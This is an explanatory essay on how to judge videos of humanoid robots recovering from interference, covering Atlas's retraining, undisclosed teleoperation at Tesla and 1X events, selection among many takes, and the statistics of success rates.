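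A policy trained only on demonstrations without mistakes is badly prepared for mistakes. In an invented example, a task needs 100 predictions, with a 1% chance at each one that something goes wrong. A robot that can't recover finishes about 37% of attempts (0.99 to the power of 100). If it recovers from nine mishaps out of ten, it finishes about 90% (0.999 to the power of 100), even though its ordinary movements are no better. A few well-chosen demonstrations of recovery can therefore help more than many additional smooth demonstrations.

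Atlas could reopen the lid because its training demonstrations had changed. An earlier version with the same algorithm could not deal with a closed lid, and Boston Dynamics credits the policy's reactions "purely" to experiences in training. The footage therefore doesn't establish that Atlas worked out what had happened and what to do about it, as a viewer might conclude. It is good evidence that Atlas learned to recover from a kind of disturbance within its training coverage, but very weak evidence that it would cope with a kind nobody had demonstrated, such as a lid that someone had taped shut.

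Even in the kinds of situations the demonstrations covered, the robot still had to adapt, because the lid won't have closed at exactly the same moment as in any demonstration, with the hands and parts in the same places. The footage therefore supports the claim that the robot can handle cases similar to its demonstrations, rather than only replay a recorded fix. We don't know how similar those cases must be, because Boston Dynamics did not publish the number of recovery demonstrations or the success rate before and after adding them.

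The press release calls the researchers' interference "unexpected". Its timing may have been, since nothing in the description of the policy suggests that the robot received a warning, but the team had prepared for a closing lid. Boston Dynamics disclosed the retraining when it released the video, and The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and TRI use large behavior models to train Atlas humanoid* (2025) repeated the disclosure a day later. People who saw only the video or the press release would have missed it.

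### Is it fair to train for the test?

An engineer could reply that training a robot on these disturbances is good practice. Parts fall and lids close in any workshop, so it would be negligent to send out a robot that had never practised dealing with either. We don't think less of a driver's braking because they practised emergency stops, and the same could be said of a robot's recoveries.

The reply is right about the engineering, and the method seems easy to extend. Boston Dynamics tests each policy on a set of tasks and uses the results to decide what to demonstrate next, so a failure in testing can lead to new training data. Adding a recovery takes demonstrations by an operator and some retraining, but no new program. Russ Tedrake, who leads the work on these models at Toyota Research Institute, expects stronger models to need fewer demonstrations for each skill. Boston Dynamics also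 reports growing evidence that policies trained on many tasks recover better than specialized policies, though it gives no figures for Atlas.

How much this helps depends on where the robot works. In a factory cell with the same cart and bins every day, engineers can watch for a few months, list what goes wrong and cover nearly all of it. In a home or on a building site, the list keeps growing. Adding a recovery may take little work, but somebody has to think of the problem or see it happen first, and the robot will probably fail in the meantime. Neither organization has said how many hours of demonstrations a new recovery takes, so outsiders can't check how much work the method requires.

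The video is therefore still worth considering if the team trained the robot for likely disturbances, but a buyer needs to ask which disturbances the training covered and compare them with what happens on their own site.

### Why a moved box is often easy

The blog post's examples of recovery don't include a sliding box, and the team may not have needed special demonstrations for it. Atlas's policy repeatedly predicts the next movements from recent observations and the instruction, rather than following one plan for the whole task. If the operators placed the box in many different spots during training, a box that has slid half a metre to the left looks much like one that started there, and the policy can do what it would have done from that position.

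A part on the floor was probably outside this range, even though a person would see it as an equally small problem. If operators never drop anything while recording demonstrations, the robot gets no examples of picking something up from the ground. How surprising an event looks on video therefore doesn't reliably show how far it is from the training data.

Repeatedly sliding the box away from Atlas with a hockey stick shows that the first correction was not a fluke, but it doesn't add a new kind of test. Software that measures the position of a box and heads for it has no more difficulty with the fifth slide than with the first. The repetition is easy to misread for a similar reason: Science Space Robots called Atlas "undaunted" as it kept going after the box, as though it might have become discouraged like a person.

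The timing of a move matters more than the number of moves. If someone moves the box early in a reach, the robot's hands are still near their usual starting position, and ordinary demonstrations cover the new scene well. If the box moves when the robot is already crouching with its hands around it, the robot is in a posture from late in the task while the box is positioned as it would be near the start, a combination that few ordinary demonstrations contain.

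Chi and colleagues tested this sort of interference in 2023. Three of them, Siyuan Feng, Eric Cousineau and Benjamin Burchfiel, later worked on the Atlas project. Their robot arm had learned from human demonstrations to push a T-shaped block across a table into a matching outline and then move to an end zone. When a person shifted the block while the arm was making its final adjustments, the arm started pushing from the opposite side. When the person moved the block while the arm was heading to the end zone, the arm went back, corrected the block's position and set off again. The arm also stayed on course, with some jitter, while a person waved a hand in front of one camera for three seconds.

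Chi and colleagues concluded that the policy might be able to produce new behaviour in response to unfamiliar observations. The tests with the block give this only modest support. Pushing a block into place takes many small corrections, so ordinary demonstrations often show the block in slightly wrong positions. The block also lay flat on the table throughout. Another of their tasks gives better support, because the arm picked up a dropped mug again although nobody had demonstrated this.

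A policy therefore sometimes recovers from situations its training did not cover, but not reliably. The first versions of the Atlas policy used a similar architecture on a much larger scale, and they still could not deal with a dropped part until the team demonstrated how.

### What makes interference harder

Interference is harder for a robot to handle once it is holding something. If somebody tugs at a Spot leg in Atlas's hands, the force changes before there is much to see, and the hands may hide the point of contact from the head cameras. Boston Dynamics lists images and the robot's posture, but not touch, as the policy's inputs, and it names using touch feedback to control grip force as a subject for future research. A part can also slip out of a gripper in far less than 0.8 seconds. Chi and colleagues' arm had an easier task, because the block that somebody nudged was on a table rather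 than in a gripper.

Hidden objects are a different problem. A box that slides to the left is still in view, but a part that rolls under the cart may not be. Once the observations that the policy uses no longer show the part, its input doesn't indicate where the part went or even that it exists. The robot then has to search. Operators could demonstrate this, since the policy can turn the head and move the feet. The waving hand in the 2023 test was less demanding because the block stayed in place while it was hidden from the camera. Moving the block while it was hidden would have made the test harder.

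The current view also doesn't always show how far the task has got. A closed bin looks the same whether it is empty or full. If somebody takes a face plate out of the bin and puts it back on the cart, Atlas can pack it again, because the plate's position shows what remains. If somebody swaps a full closed bin for an empty closed one, the images may not show that the work has to start over. In the unpacking task, the policy didn't keep track of the larger stages by itself. A new written instruction started each of the three parts, and Boston Dynamics doesn't explain whether a person or another program sent it.

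The hardest interference to handle may be the kind that someone means as a message. A worker might close the lid because the bin is full, or slide the box away because a customer has cancelled the order. The cameras would record the same scene as in the video, and a policy that had learned to reopen lids would probably reopen this one, because a closed lid was an obstacle in the demonstrations. To treat a closed lid as a request to stop, the robot would need a different instruction, or training in which it sometimes had to leave the lid shut.

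## Who was controlling the robot

Footage of an operator teaching Atlas to reopen a lid would look much like the published video, because in both a lid closes and the robot's hands lift it again. In the teaching session the operator noticed the closed lid, but in the published video, according to the company, a neural network responded to it. Viewers who don't know which one they are watching can't credit the recovery to the robot.

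### Five degrees of human control

The table shows what happens when somebody moves a cup that a robot is reaching for, depending on what another person is doing off camera.

| Degree of human control | What the person does | What happens when the cup moves | What a successful grasp shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Steers the hands throughout | The person sees the cup and steers towards it | The arm and hand are good enough |
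| Choice of task and moment | Picks the cup and gives the start signal | The software has to follow the cup | The software followed it, if nobody restarted the robot |
| Standby | Watches, and takes over if the robot gets stuck | Either the software or the person follows the cup | Little, until we know who was in control just then |
| Replay | Recorded the movement earlier | The hand closes where the cup used to be | The robot was not replaying blindly |
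| Full autonomy | Nothing while the robot works | The software has to follow the cup | The software coped on this occasion |

A teleoperator usually sees through the robot's cameras and can easily find a cup that someone has moved. A video of a robot finding the cup is therefore evidence of the robot's robustness only if another source establishes that nobody was steering. A video of a robot staying upright after a shove can be evidence even with a teleoperator, because software may well be keeping the robot balanced while a person moves its arms.

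Boston Dynamics said SpotMini worked by itself after a start signal. A robot that works this way has to follow a cup without help when someone moves it. But the operator can restart the robot after a failure, and editing can make two attempts look like one.

Videos are hardest to judge when an operator is on standby, because the operator is most likely to step in just after the interference. Suppose that in a 60-second clip of a robot clearing a table, somebody moves a cup, and an operator steers the robot for the three seconds it takes to reach it. The robot worked by itself for 95% of the clip, but the operator did all of the recovering.

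Some companies sell this arrangement openly. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says its factory robot AIR starts every job under an operator's control. Software learns from recordings of this work until the robot can do the task itself, typically within a month, and the operator then stays on hand for anything new. Two videos of AIR at the same workbench, filmed a few weeks apart, could look alike but involve very different amounts of human control. One remedy is to count takeovers as failures. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that when Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, runs tests in unfamiliar homes, it aborts any attempt in which a person has to step in for safety and counts it as failed.

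Replay often fails even without interference. *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) reports that a wheeled robot never completed a whole task by replaying a demonstration, even with every object back in its original place. When the robot replayed a half-turn with a radius of one metre, its base was more than 10 cm off on average. An arm bolted to a table would do better, but it could grasp a moved cup only if the person put the cup where the recorded motion would take the arm anyway. That is hard to stage if the person moves the cup several times in different directions.

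A robot replaying stored movements can still recover from a shove. A dancing humanoid could follow a stored routine while its balance software corrects for the kicks, and on film it would seem to work out how to resume the dance.

Even a fully autonomous robot may not be useful. In February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts and backflips at a televised gala in Beijing. Understanding AI (2026) writes that nobody teleoperated them, but that the routine reveals little about whether they can do useful work, which mostly involves handling objects.

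### A three-course meal

In January 2024, researchers at Stanford released Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that costs about $32,000 to build. To control it, an operator stands behind it, tethered to its base at the waist, and moves a second pair of mechanical arms, which the robot's arms copy. A video of it cooking a three-course meal went viral, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford students win hearts in China with US$32,000 household robot*.

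Fu and colleagues list the meal as an example of what people can do with the teleoperation system. The robot learned to do seven shorter tasks by itself, including frying and serving a single piece of shrimp. The Decoder's *Watch a low-cost, all-purpose robot fry shrimp autonomously* (2024) reported that Fu also took the robot home to do laundry and water plants, and that he said it was teleoperated "for now".

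The researchers had therefore disclosed the teleoperation, but not everyone who saw the videos knew about it. On 4 January, the AI researcher Jim Fan shared the project in a post, reproduced by DailyAI, saying it could cook a meal "with human teleoperation". The same day, in *Mobile ALOHA*, a message to a robotics mailing list, Timm (2024) admired the videos but found it sometimes unclear which parts were autonomous. In April, a Stanford University (2024) article noted that some of the filmed tasks "weren't autonomous".

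The success rates were also misreported. The South China Morning Post gave a rate of at least 80% for several tasks, including cooking shrimp. In the paper, the robot wiped up spilled wine in 19 of 20 attempts but cooked the shrimp in only two of five.

A task much less famous than the meal is better evidence about interference. The robot drove round a kitchen island. Whenever a person approached it from the front, it had to stop, give a high five and wait until the person had moved out of its way. It completed the whole task autonomously in 17 of 20 attempts. The researchers had trained it on 20 demonstrations of exactly this situation, so the result is evidence of robustness within that narrow range.

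### Optimus folds a shirt and serves drinks

Later in January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video captioned "Optimus folds a shirt", in which Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, took a shirt out of a basket and folded it. A gloved hand briefly appeared at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's hands. New Atlas' *Busted* reports that a viewer pointed out the glove within a few minutes and that Musk posted a correction about 20 minutes later.

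Musk wrote that "Optimus cannot yet do this autonomously", in a note quoted in The Independent's *Musk’s video of Tesla robot folding shirts has people questioning*. He added that it would one day do so without needing a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it. The note disclosed that the robot had an operator and that the setting was simplified. Viewers could see the simplified setting in the video, but could detect the operator only by spotting the glove.

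On 10 October 2024, about 20 of Tesla's Optimus robots danced, posed for photographs and poured drinks among the guests at an event near Los Angeles. Musk correctly announced that Optimus was "not a canned video". He did not reveal that people were assisting the robots remotely, according to Benzinga's *Tesla's Optimus Robots Were Remotely Assisted By Humans At 'We, Robot' Event*.

Some guests learned about the human assistance by asking. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* recounts that when one guest asked the robot behind the bar whether someone was controlling it, a voice replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human." Guest Robert Scoble shared videos of the robots before learning about the remote assistance, according to TechSpot. Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* reports that an engineer told Scoble AI was controlling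 the robots when they walked. If the engineer was right, software controlled the robots' walking and humans assisted with the rest.

Six days after the event, Tesla engineer Milan Kovac confirmed that "of course" the robots were "human assisted to some extent" (Axios, *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*, 2024). This leaves open which movements people controlled, and when. Tesla may have had an innocent reason for using operators. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a newspaper report that Musk had asked for the robots at short notice.

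Kovac also described an unstaged disturbance, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Engineer Admits Optimus Robots Were 'Human Assisted To Some Extent'*. Someone's handbag caught a robot's hand, and the robot fell over despite the human assistance. One fall among 20 robots in a packed crowd is not a bad result, and Tesla deserves credit for mentioning it, but we don't know how many other bumps the robots withstood.

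### NEO before and after its launch

On 28 October 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In one of the first press tests, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all these movements, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The company was open about this, and in The Wall Street Journal's video of its test, published on launch day, the operator explained that he was in another room of the building.

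According to the reviewer Marques Brownlee, 1X had labelled the two scenes in which NEO worked without an operator, one where it answered the door and one where it put away dishes. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, replied that every action the on-screen text presented as AI was "100% autonomous". He hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but chose not to promise it. Token Runner reproduces both men's remarks. 1X's disclosure was much better than Tesla's because it came with the video, but viewers had to understand that an operator was controlling the robot in the unlabelled scenes.

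In January 2026, 1X announced a model that it said would let NEO attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places (1X, 2026). BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that NEO could do only the most basic things by itself, such as opening a door, and probably couldn't handle a task longer than 30 seconds. OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X had not said which functions would be fully autonomous.

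On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a factory in California. The first robots were going to the company's research laboratory and home tests, with customer shipments still planned for 2026. In November, SMARTmania was still writing that the first owners would receive a robot that does basic tasks alone. For other chores, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee who steers NEO remotely, or can steer it personally with a headset. These sessions also produce training data.

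An owner who has booked a session knows who is steering. Someone who later sees a clip of that session online may not.

### How makers label their videos

Chris Matthieu, an executive at the camera maker RealSense, said in an AFP report carried by Mediafax in June 2026 that most humanoids people see are either remote-controlled or limited to very specific routes and tasks. This is one executive's impression, but if it is even roughly right, viewers shouldn't assume that a robot in an unlabeled video is autonomous.

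On 28 October 2026, Token Runner examined ten videos from six makers, looking for a statement about autonomy in the video or on the maker's own page. It found one for three videos, all by Figure, and classed a video by the Chinese company AgiBot as partly labelled. It found no statement for five videos, three by Boston Dynamics and one each by the Chinese companies Unitree and UBTECH. It did not check the 1X video for a statement because there were no captions to read.

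The count is too small and uneven to estimate a rate for the industry. Figure made all the clearly labelled videos and Boston Dynamics made most of the unlabelled ones, so with one video per company, only one of six would have been clearly labelled. The result also depends on which of a company's videos is chosen. Unitree's launch film for its H2-X robot had no label, but the company had marked a September post as "Fully Autonomous". If the unchecked 1X video was the one Brownlee and Børnich discussed, it probably belongs with the partly labelled ones.

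Token Runner also writes that none of the videos states when a person is steering, but it checked only nine of the ten. It is careful to note that a label records what the maker claims, and that nobody has verified that the robots behaved as labelled. A missing label doesn't prove that a robot was teleoperated either.

Where the label appears also matters. 1X's post of the NEO launch video on X drew more than 69 million impressions. The video apparently included a label, but the text of the post did not. Someone who saw only a short clip or a still image could have missed the on-screen text.

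A general label such as "autonomous" is less useful on a video of interference than one that specifies who or what was controlling the robot in the seconds after someone pushed it or moved the cup. If only part of the video is labelled, the label may not cover those seconds.

### The case for teleoperation

Sanctuary AI, which makes humanoid robots, states in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that people teleoperate its robots in most of the videos in one of its series. It gives two reasons. A robot that learns from demonstrations needs many of them, including recordings of how objects feel to the touch, and teleoperation provides these. Teleoperation also tests the hardware, since there is little point in training software to pick up a glass if the robot's fingers can't hold one.

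Both reasons are sound. Mobile ALOHA learned most of its tasks from 50 teleoperated demonstrations each, and Atlas learned its recoveries from an operator. A clip of a robot retrieving a stolen cup could even show someone teleoperating it to record a demonstration, from which the robot will later learn to retrieve cups by itself.

A video of a remotely operated robot also shows what the hardware can do. If an operator can use the robot to grasp a moving cup, its arm is fast enough and its fingers are dexterous enough, so the remaining problem is software. Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas took this view of Tesla's event, calling it "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility", according to Axios. Failures are harder to interpret. NEO spent two minutes on one garment, which may reflect slow robot hands, an awkward headset or an unpractised operator.

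Sanctuary AI agrees that transparency is key, but it argues that asking whether a robot is autonomous "misses the bigger picture". That may be true for somebody who wants to know how robot companies collect data, but the question matters most to a buyer who wants to know whether the robot will cope when a child moves a cup. New Atlas objected to the shirt video on these grounds. It criticized videos that seem to imply autonomy until somebody notices the operator, but it did not object to remote control itself.

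### Can viewers tell?

Viewers spotted the glove in the shirt video and correctly concluded that the robot was teleoperated. Entrepreneur reported that each robot at Tesla's event had an employee with a signalling device nearby. This suggested teleoperation, but Scoble learned how the robots were controlled by asking an engineer. In both cases, people had evidence of teleoperation besides the robots' movements.

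Gestures are less reliable evidence of an operator. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some viewers thought an operator was taking off a headset, and that the cause is unknown. The guess is reasonable, because Tesla had used operators before. But Tesla has also trained its robots on recordings of workers in headsets, and a policy can learn irrelevant behaviours from such recordings. If some recordings continued until the worker removed the headset, the robot could in principle have learned that gesture from them. Viewers have also accused Figure of teleoperation during a long live broadcast.

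Hesitation is no better as a sign of a human operator, because it depends on practice. Fu and colleagues asked eight students to steer their robot through two tasks, five times each. The average time fell from 46 seconds to 28 for wiping up wine, and from 75 seconds to 36 for putting pots in a cabinet. A practised operator may hesitate very little. A policy can also pause, because its predictions conflict or because it learned from people who paused.

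Viewers can measure the robot's reaction delay by counting frames, but a delay of half a second fits either a human operator or an autonomous policy. A person typically takes about a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected, and the connection and the robot add further delay. The Atlas policy, running at normal speed, waits 0.4 seconds on average for new images, plus computing time.

A very short delay is more informative. If the robot's hand changes course within a tenth of a second (three frames of ordinary video) of the interference, it reacted too quickly for an operator who didn't know what was coming. This inference holds only if nobody rehearsed the interference and the footage runs at its true speed. At triple speed, a delay of 0.3 seconds appears as 0.1.

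A weak sign such as hesitation should change a viewer's estimate only slightly. In an invented example, people steer the robots in 100 of 200 clips, and the robot hesitates in 60 of those clips and 40 of the others. Seeing hesitation should then raise the viewer's probability of teleoperation from 50% to only 60%. A visible control glove would be far stronger evidence, but operators rarely appear on camera, so its absence is little evidence against teleoperation. If a glove is visible in two of the 100 teleoperated clips and in none of the others, the probability of teleoperation for a clip without a glove is still 49.5% (98 out of 198).

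Makers can build in a better sign of who is controlling the robot. According to SMARTmania, NEO has light rings where its ears would be, and they change colour while a 1X employee is connected. A viewer who knows the colours could tell who is in control when somebody moves the cup, if the robot's head is in the picture and 1X uses the lights the same way in its own videos.

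## How many attempts lie behind the clip

Coloured lights on a robot's head can help viewers tell whether someone was steering it, but they don't show how often the robot failed before the published take. In October 2018, Boston Dynamics posted a short clip of Atlas bounding up a set of blocks. That take required more than 20 tries, according to a Wired report cited in Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* (2018). Raibert said at a Wired event that what the company's videos show is "not the average behavior or the typical behavior".

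A former employee told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution much the same, calling the videos "an accurate representation of the best trials". He said staff shared reels of the failures among themselves. The Atlas clip shows parkour, not interference, but a company can choose its best take of a shove or a stolen box in the same way.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose somebody knocks a box out of a robot's hands, and the robot retrieves it with probability p in any one take. It fails with probability 1 − p, so it fails in all of n takes with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one take worth publishing is therefore:

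1 − (1 − p)^n

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one successful clip in 20 takes. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to produce one, and the two clips may look the same.

Bayes' rule shows how much a viewer should learn from such a clip. The viewer multiplies their prior odds that the robot is strong by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clip if the robot is strong divided by the probability of seeing it if the robot is weak. For the best of 20 takes, the ratio is 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14. A viewer who thought the robot had a 50% chance of being strong should raise that to only 53%.

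Suppose instead that the company announces a single take in advance and shows it whatever happens. The strong robot then succeeds with probability 90% and the weak one with probability 10%, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 9. The same viewer should move from 50% to 90% confidence that the robot is strong.

| Takes the company is willing to film | Weak robot gives a good clip | Strong robot gives a good clip | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the robot is strong |
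|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 1.01 | 50% |

The first column shows how many takes a company was willing to film, which may be more than it did film. A company willing to film 20 takes may have stopped after the third. A truthful statement that the first take worked would be as good as an advance announcement, although "first take" can leave out rehearsals and earlier days of filming.

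Selection also happens after filming. If ten companies each film one take of a weak robot that succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them has a success to post. People will share that clip and never hear about the other takes.

Choosing the best take can only partly make up for a low success rate. In 20 takes, a robot that succeeds once in 100 attempts has an 18% chance of producing a good clip, and one that succeeds once in 1,000 has a 2% chance. To have a 95% chance of a good clip, a company needs 29 takes if the robot succeeds 10% of the time and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. At five minutes per take, including the time to put the box back, that is about two and a half hours and 25 hours, respectively. A good clip is therefore fair evidence that the robot isn't hopeless, but it is weak evidence that the robot is good.

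Knowing the number of takes can reverse a viewer's conclusion about a robot's reliability. If a company disclosed that its robot failed 19 times before succeeding on the 20th take, a viewer could practically rule out a 90% success rate, even though the footage would be the same. Axios reported that in the Twitter argument after the 2018 Atlas clip, the Economist journalist Hal Hodson suggested that companies state the number of runs per video.

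### Takes are rarely independent or alike

The formula assumes that the result of one take doesn't affect the next and that p stays the same from take to take. Neither was true when Boston Dynamics filmed the two-robot Atlas parkour routine covered in Hackaday's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Dynamic Duo Tackles Obstacle Course* (2021).

Boston Dynamics described the day in *Build it, break it, fix it*. A robot fell while vaulting over a beam in two of the first four runs. On the fifth, hydraulic fluid sprayed out of one robot's left knee and the robot collapsed. Technicians replaced a hose, and the robots then stayed on their feet for several runs before giving the near-perfect performance used in the final cut.

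After each run, engineers studied the robots' logs and adjusted the code. The robots in the published run therefore had somewhat better software than the ones that fell in the morning, so the success rate for the whole day would underestimate theirs. One failure can also make the next more likely. Boston Dynamics thinks an earlier fall may have dented the hose.

Engineers sometimes discard a take even though the robot completed the stunt. Boston Dynamics describes one in which both robots landed two synchronized backflips, but one stumbled slightly while pumping its arm afterwards. The engineers went straight back to making changes for another take. The "more than 20 tries" behind the 2018 clip may also include runs in which Atlas got up the blocks but did not look good enough, so counting them all as falls could judge the robot too harshly.

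### What a full count can establish

If a company publishes every attempt, selection is no longer a problem, but the results still depend partly on luck. Suppose the robot retrieves the box in nine out of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%, so it might fail almost half the time or hardly ever. A robot at the lower end would succeed nine or more times in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would succeed nine or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

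Other methods give slightly different intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, uses the Wilson interval, which gives 60% to 98% for the same result. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies in simulation, gives a rough margin of 19 percentage points either way. The upper limit is impossible, since 90% plus 19 points is 109%, but the paper's advice to run at least 100 attempts at a task before drawing conclusions about it is sound. At a success rate of 90%, 100 attempts reduce the margin to about six points.

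For a robot that never fails in the test, there is a short cut called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Thirty successes in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as nearly 10%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives upper limits of 13.9% after 20 straight successes and 5.8% after 50. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a company would need about 300 successes in a row. At a 1% failure rate, a warehouse robot that handles 1,000 boxes a day would drop or lose about ten a day.

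For a single announced take (n = 1), the exact version of the formula allows a failure rate of up to 95%. One success favored the strong robot over the weak one by 9 to 1 only because the example had two candidates. If the robot's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, most of that range is still possible after one success.

Comparing two robots takes even more attempts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17 (65%). If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is still about an 11% chance that the second policy is better. According to *Physical AI*, reliably telling a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 attempts with each.

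All these figures depend on the attempts being independent and alike. *Physical AI* warns that attempts may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. In an extreme hypothetical case, a robot's cameras are well calibrated on half of all days, when it always succeeds, and badly calibrated on the other half, when it always fails. Ten attempts on one good day would all succeed, and the interval would make the robot look very reliable, although its long-run success rate is 50%. Ten attempts on ten different days would be much better evidence.

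### OpenAI's hand and the plush giraffe

In October 2019, OpenAI released footage of a five-fingered robot hand manipulating a Rubik's Cube while somebody poked it with a plush giraffe. A neural network trained entirely in simulation moved the fingers. Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the network had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube.

OpenAI also published a paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which reports ten trials on the real robot for each policy, all with the same randomly drawn sequence of moves. The hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled cube and easier to set up. The full sequence had 43 steps, with 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.

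The table gives the results for the best policy, with Wilson intervals in brackets.

| How the robot sensed the cube | Half the sequence (15 face turns) | Full sequence (26 face turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, plus sensors inside the cube | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | 2 of 10 (6–51%) |
| Cameras only | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |

In the accompanying post, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), OpenAI gave the success rates as 60% and 20% without mentioning alongside them that they came from a cube with built-in sensors. It did explain that the 20% was for a maximally difficult scramble, and almost all scrambles need fewer turns.

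Akkaya and colleagues also listed the number of steps the hand completed in every trial, so readers can see how much the success rates depend on the thresholds. For the best policy, the numbers were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. The trial with 42 steps ended one short of the full sequence, and the trial with 21 ended one short of half. If the researchers had set each threshold one step lower, they would have reported 30% for the full sequence and 70% for half.

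The giraffe does not appear in these counts. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked it with a pen. They "do not quantify these experiments", but report that the hand still managed several turns and flips under all of these conditions. That is far less than solving the cube, and according to OpenAI's post, the hand performed below its peak. A caption in the paper nevertheless calls the policy "robust to all of them". Without a number of attempts or a success rate, readers can't tell whether the giraffe made a dropped cube slightly or much more likely.

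The researchers did measure the effects of some other disturbances, but only in simulation. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which, for example, one of the hand's joints suddenly stopped working. The risk of failure jumped and then gradually fell as the policy adapted. This is good evidence that the policy could adjust to a changed hand in simulation, but a frozen joint is a different kind of disturbance from a poke with a toy giraffe, and the success rates on the real robot were much lower than in simulation.

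The paper also shows that attempts with the same policy are not always alike, so a success rate can go out of date. OpenAI had earlier trained a policy to turn a block to a series of target positions, and it had averaged 18.8 successes in a row over ten trials. When the researchers ran the same policy on the updated robot, it averaged 4.0. They presume that changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop.

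### Cuts, montage and playback speed

OpenAI said that its video of a complete solve ran in real time and without edits. This rules out several tricks, but the video could still have been chosen from many attempts. A hand that completes the hardest sequence 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten takes, and the company can publish that take uncut. Viewers therefore need to know the number of attempts behind an uncut clip as much as behind an edited one.

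If a video has a cut, someone may have restarted the robot, put a box back within reach or taken over the controls during the missing time. The footage after the cut may also come from another take, perhaps with newer software. The worst place for a cut is between the interference and the recovery, because the viewer then has no evidence that the recovery followed that interference. Most cuts have an innocent purpose, such as a better camera angle, but the viewer can't check what happened in between.

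A montage joins successes from different takes, so it can make a weak robot look consistent. Suppose a video shows three recoveries, from a shove, a stolen box and a blocked door. The weak robot manages each with probability 10% and the strong robot with probability 90%, and the company is willing to film 20 takes.

If all three recoveries must happen in a single take, the weak robot's chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Its chance of doing this at least once in 20 takes is about 2%, while the strong robot is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is about 50, so a viewer who started at even odds should be 98% confident that the robot is strong. If the company can film 20 takes of each recovery and join the best ones, the weak robot has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once at each. The ratio then falls to about 1.5, and the viewer's confidence should fall to 60%.

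This calculation assumes the three recoveries are independent. If the robot's software handles all of them in the same way, the continuous take is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. It is still much stronger evidence than the montage, and the advantage grows with the number of disturbances in one take, so a long broadcast such as Figure's deserves separate attention.

Playback speed affects how capable a recovery looks. At four times normal speed, a robot that needs eight seconds to find a moved cup appears to need two, and its hesitations nearly vanish. A worker next to the robot still has to wait the full eight seconds. Speeding up a video is legitimate if the maker says so, since few people want to watch a slow robot.

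Viewers can sometimes check a video's playback speed by timing a falling object, and interference videos often include a falling box. An object dropped from rest takes √(2h/g) to fall a height h, which is about 0.45 seconds for one metre. That is 13 or 14 frames at 30 frames a second, but only about seven if the footage runs at double speed. The check works only for the part of the video that contains the fall, and a box that someone struck downwards lands sooner than one dropped from rest.

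### Advice from roboticists

For *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Ars Technica asked three roboticists what viewers should look out for. Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, recommended checking the playback speed, because "usually the robots are very slow". He would also assume a person may be controlling the robot unless the maker explicitly says it is completely autonomous, and he would ask whether the robot is in a new environment or repeating a task in the place where it learned to do it.

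Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, warned that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a dancing person can do. He told Ars Technica that many start-ups "kind of prey on that" to raise money. Viewers can easily make the same mistake when they see a humanoid pick up a box that somebody has knocked away.

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argued that a single demonstration can hardly show whether a robot can pour wine from any bottle into any glass. He thinks the real measure is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real environments.

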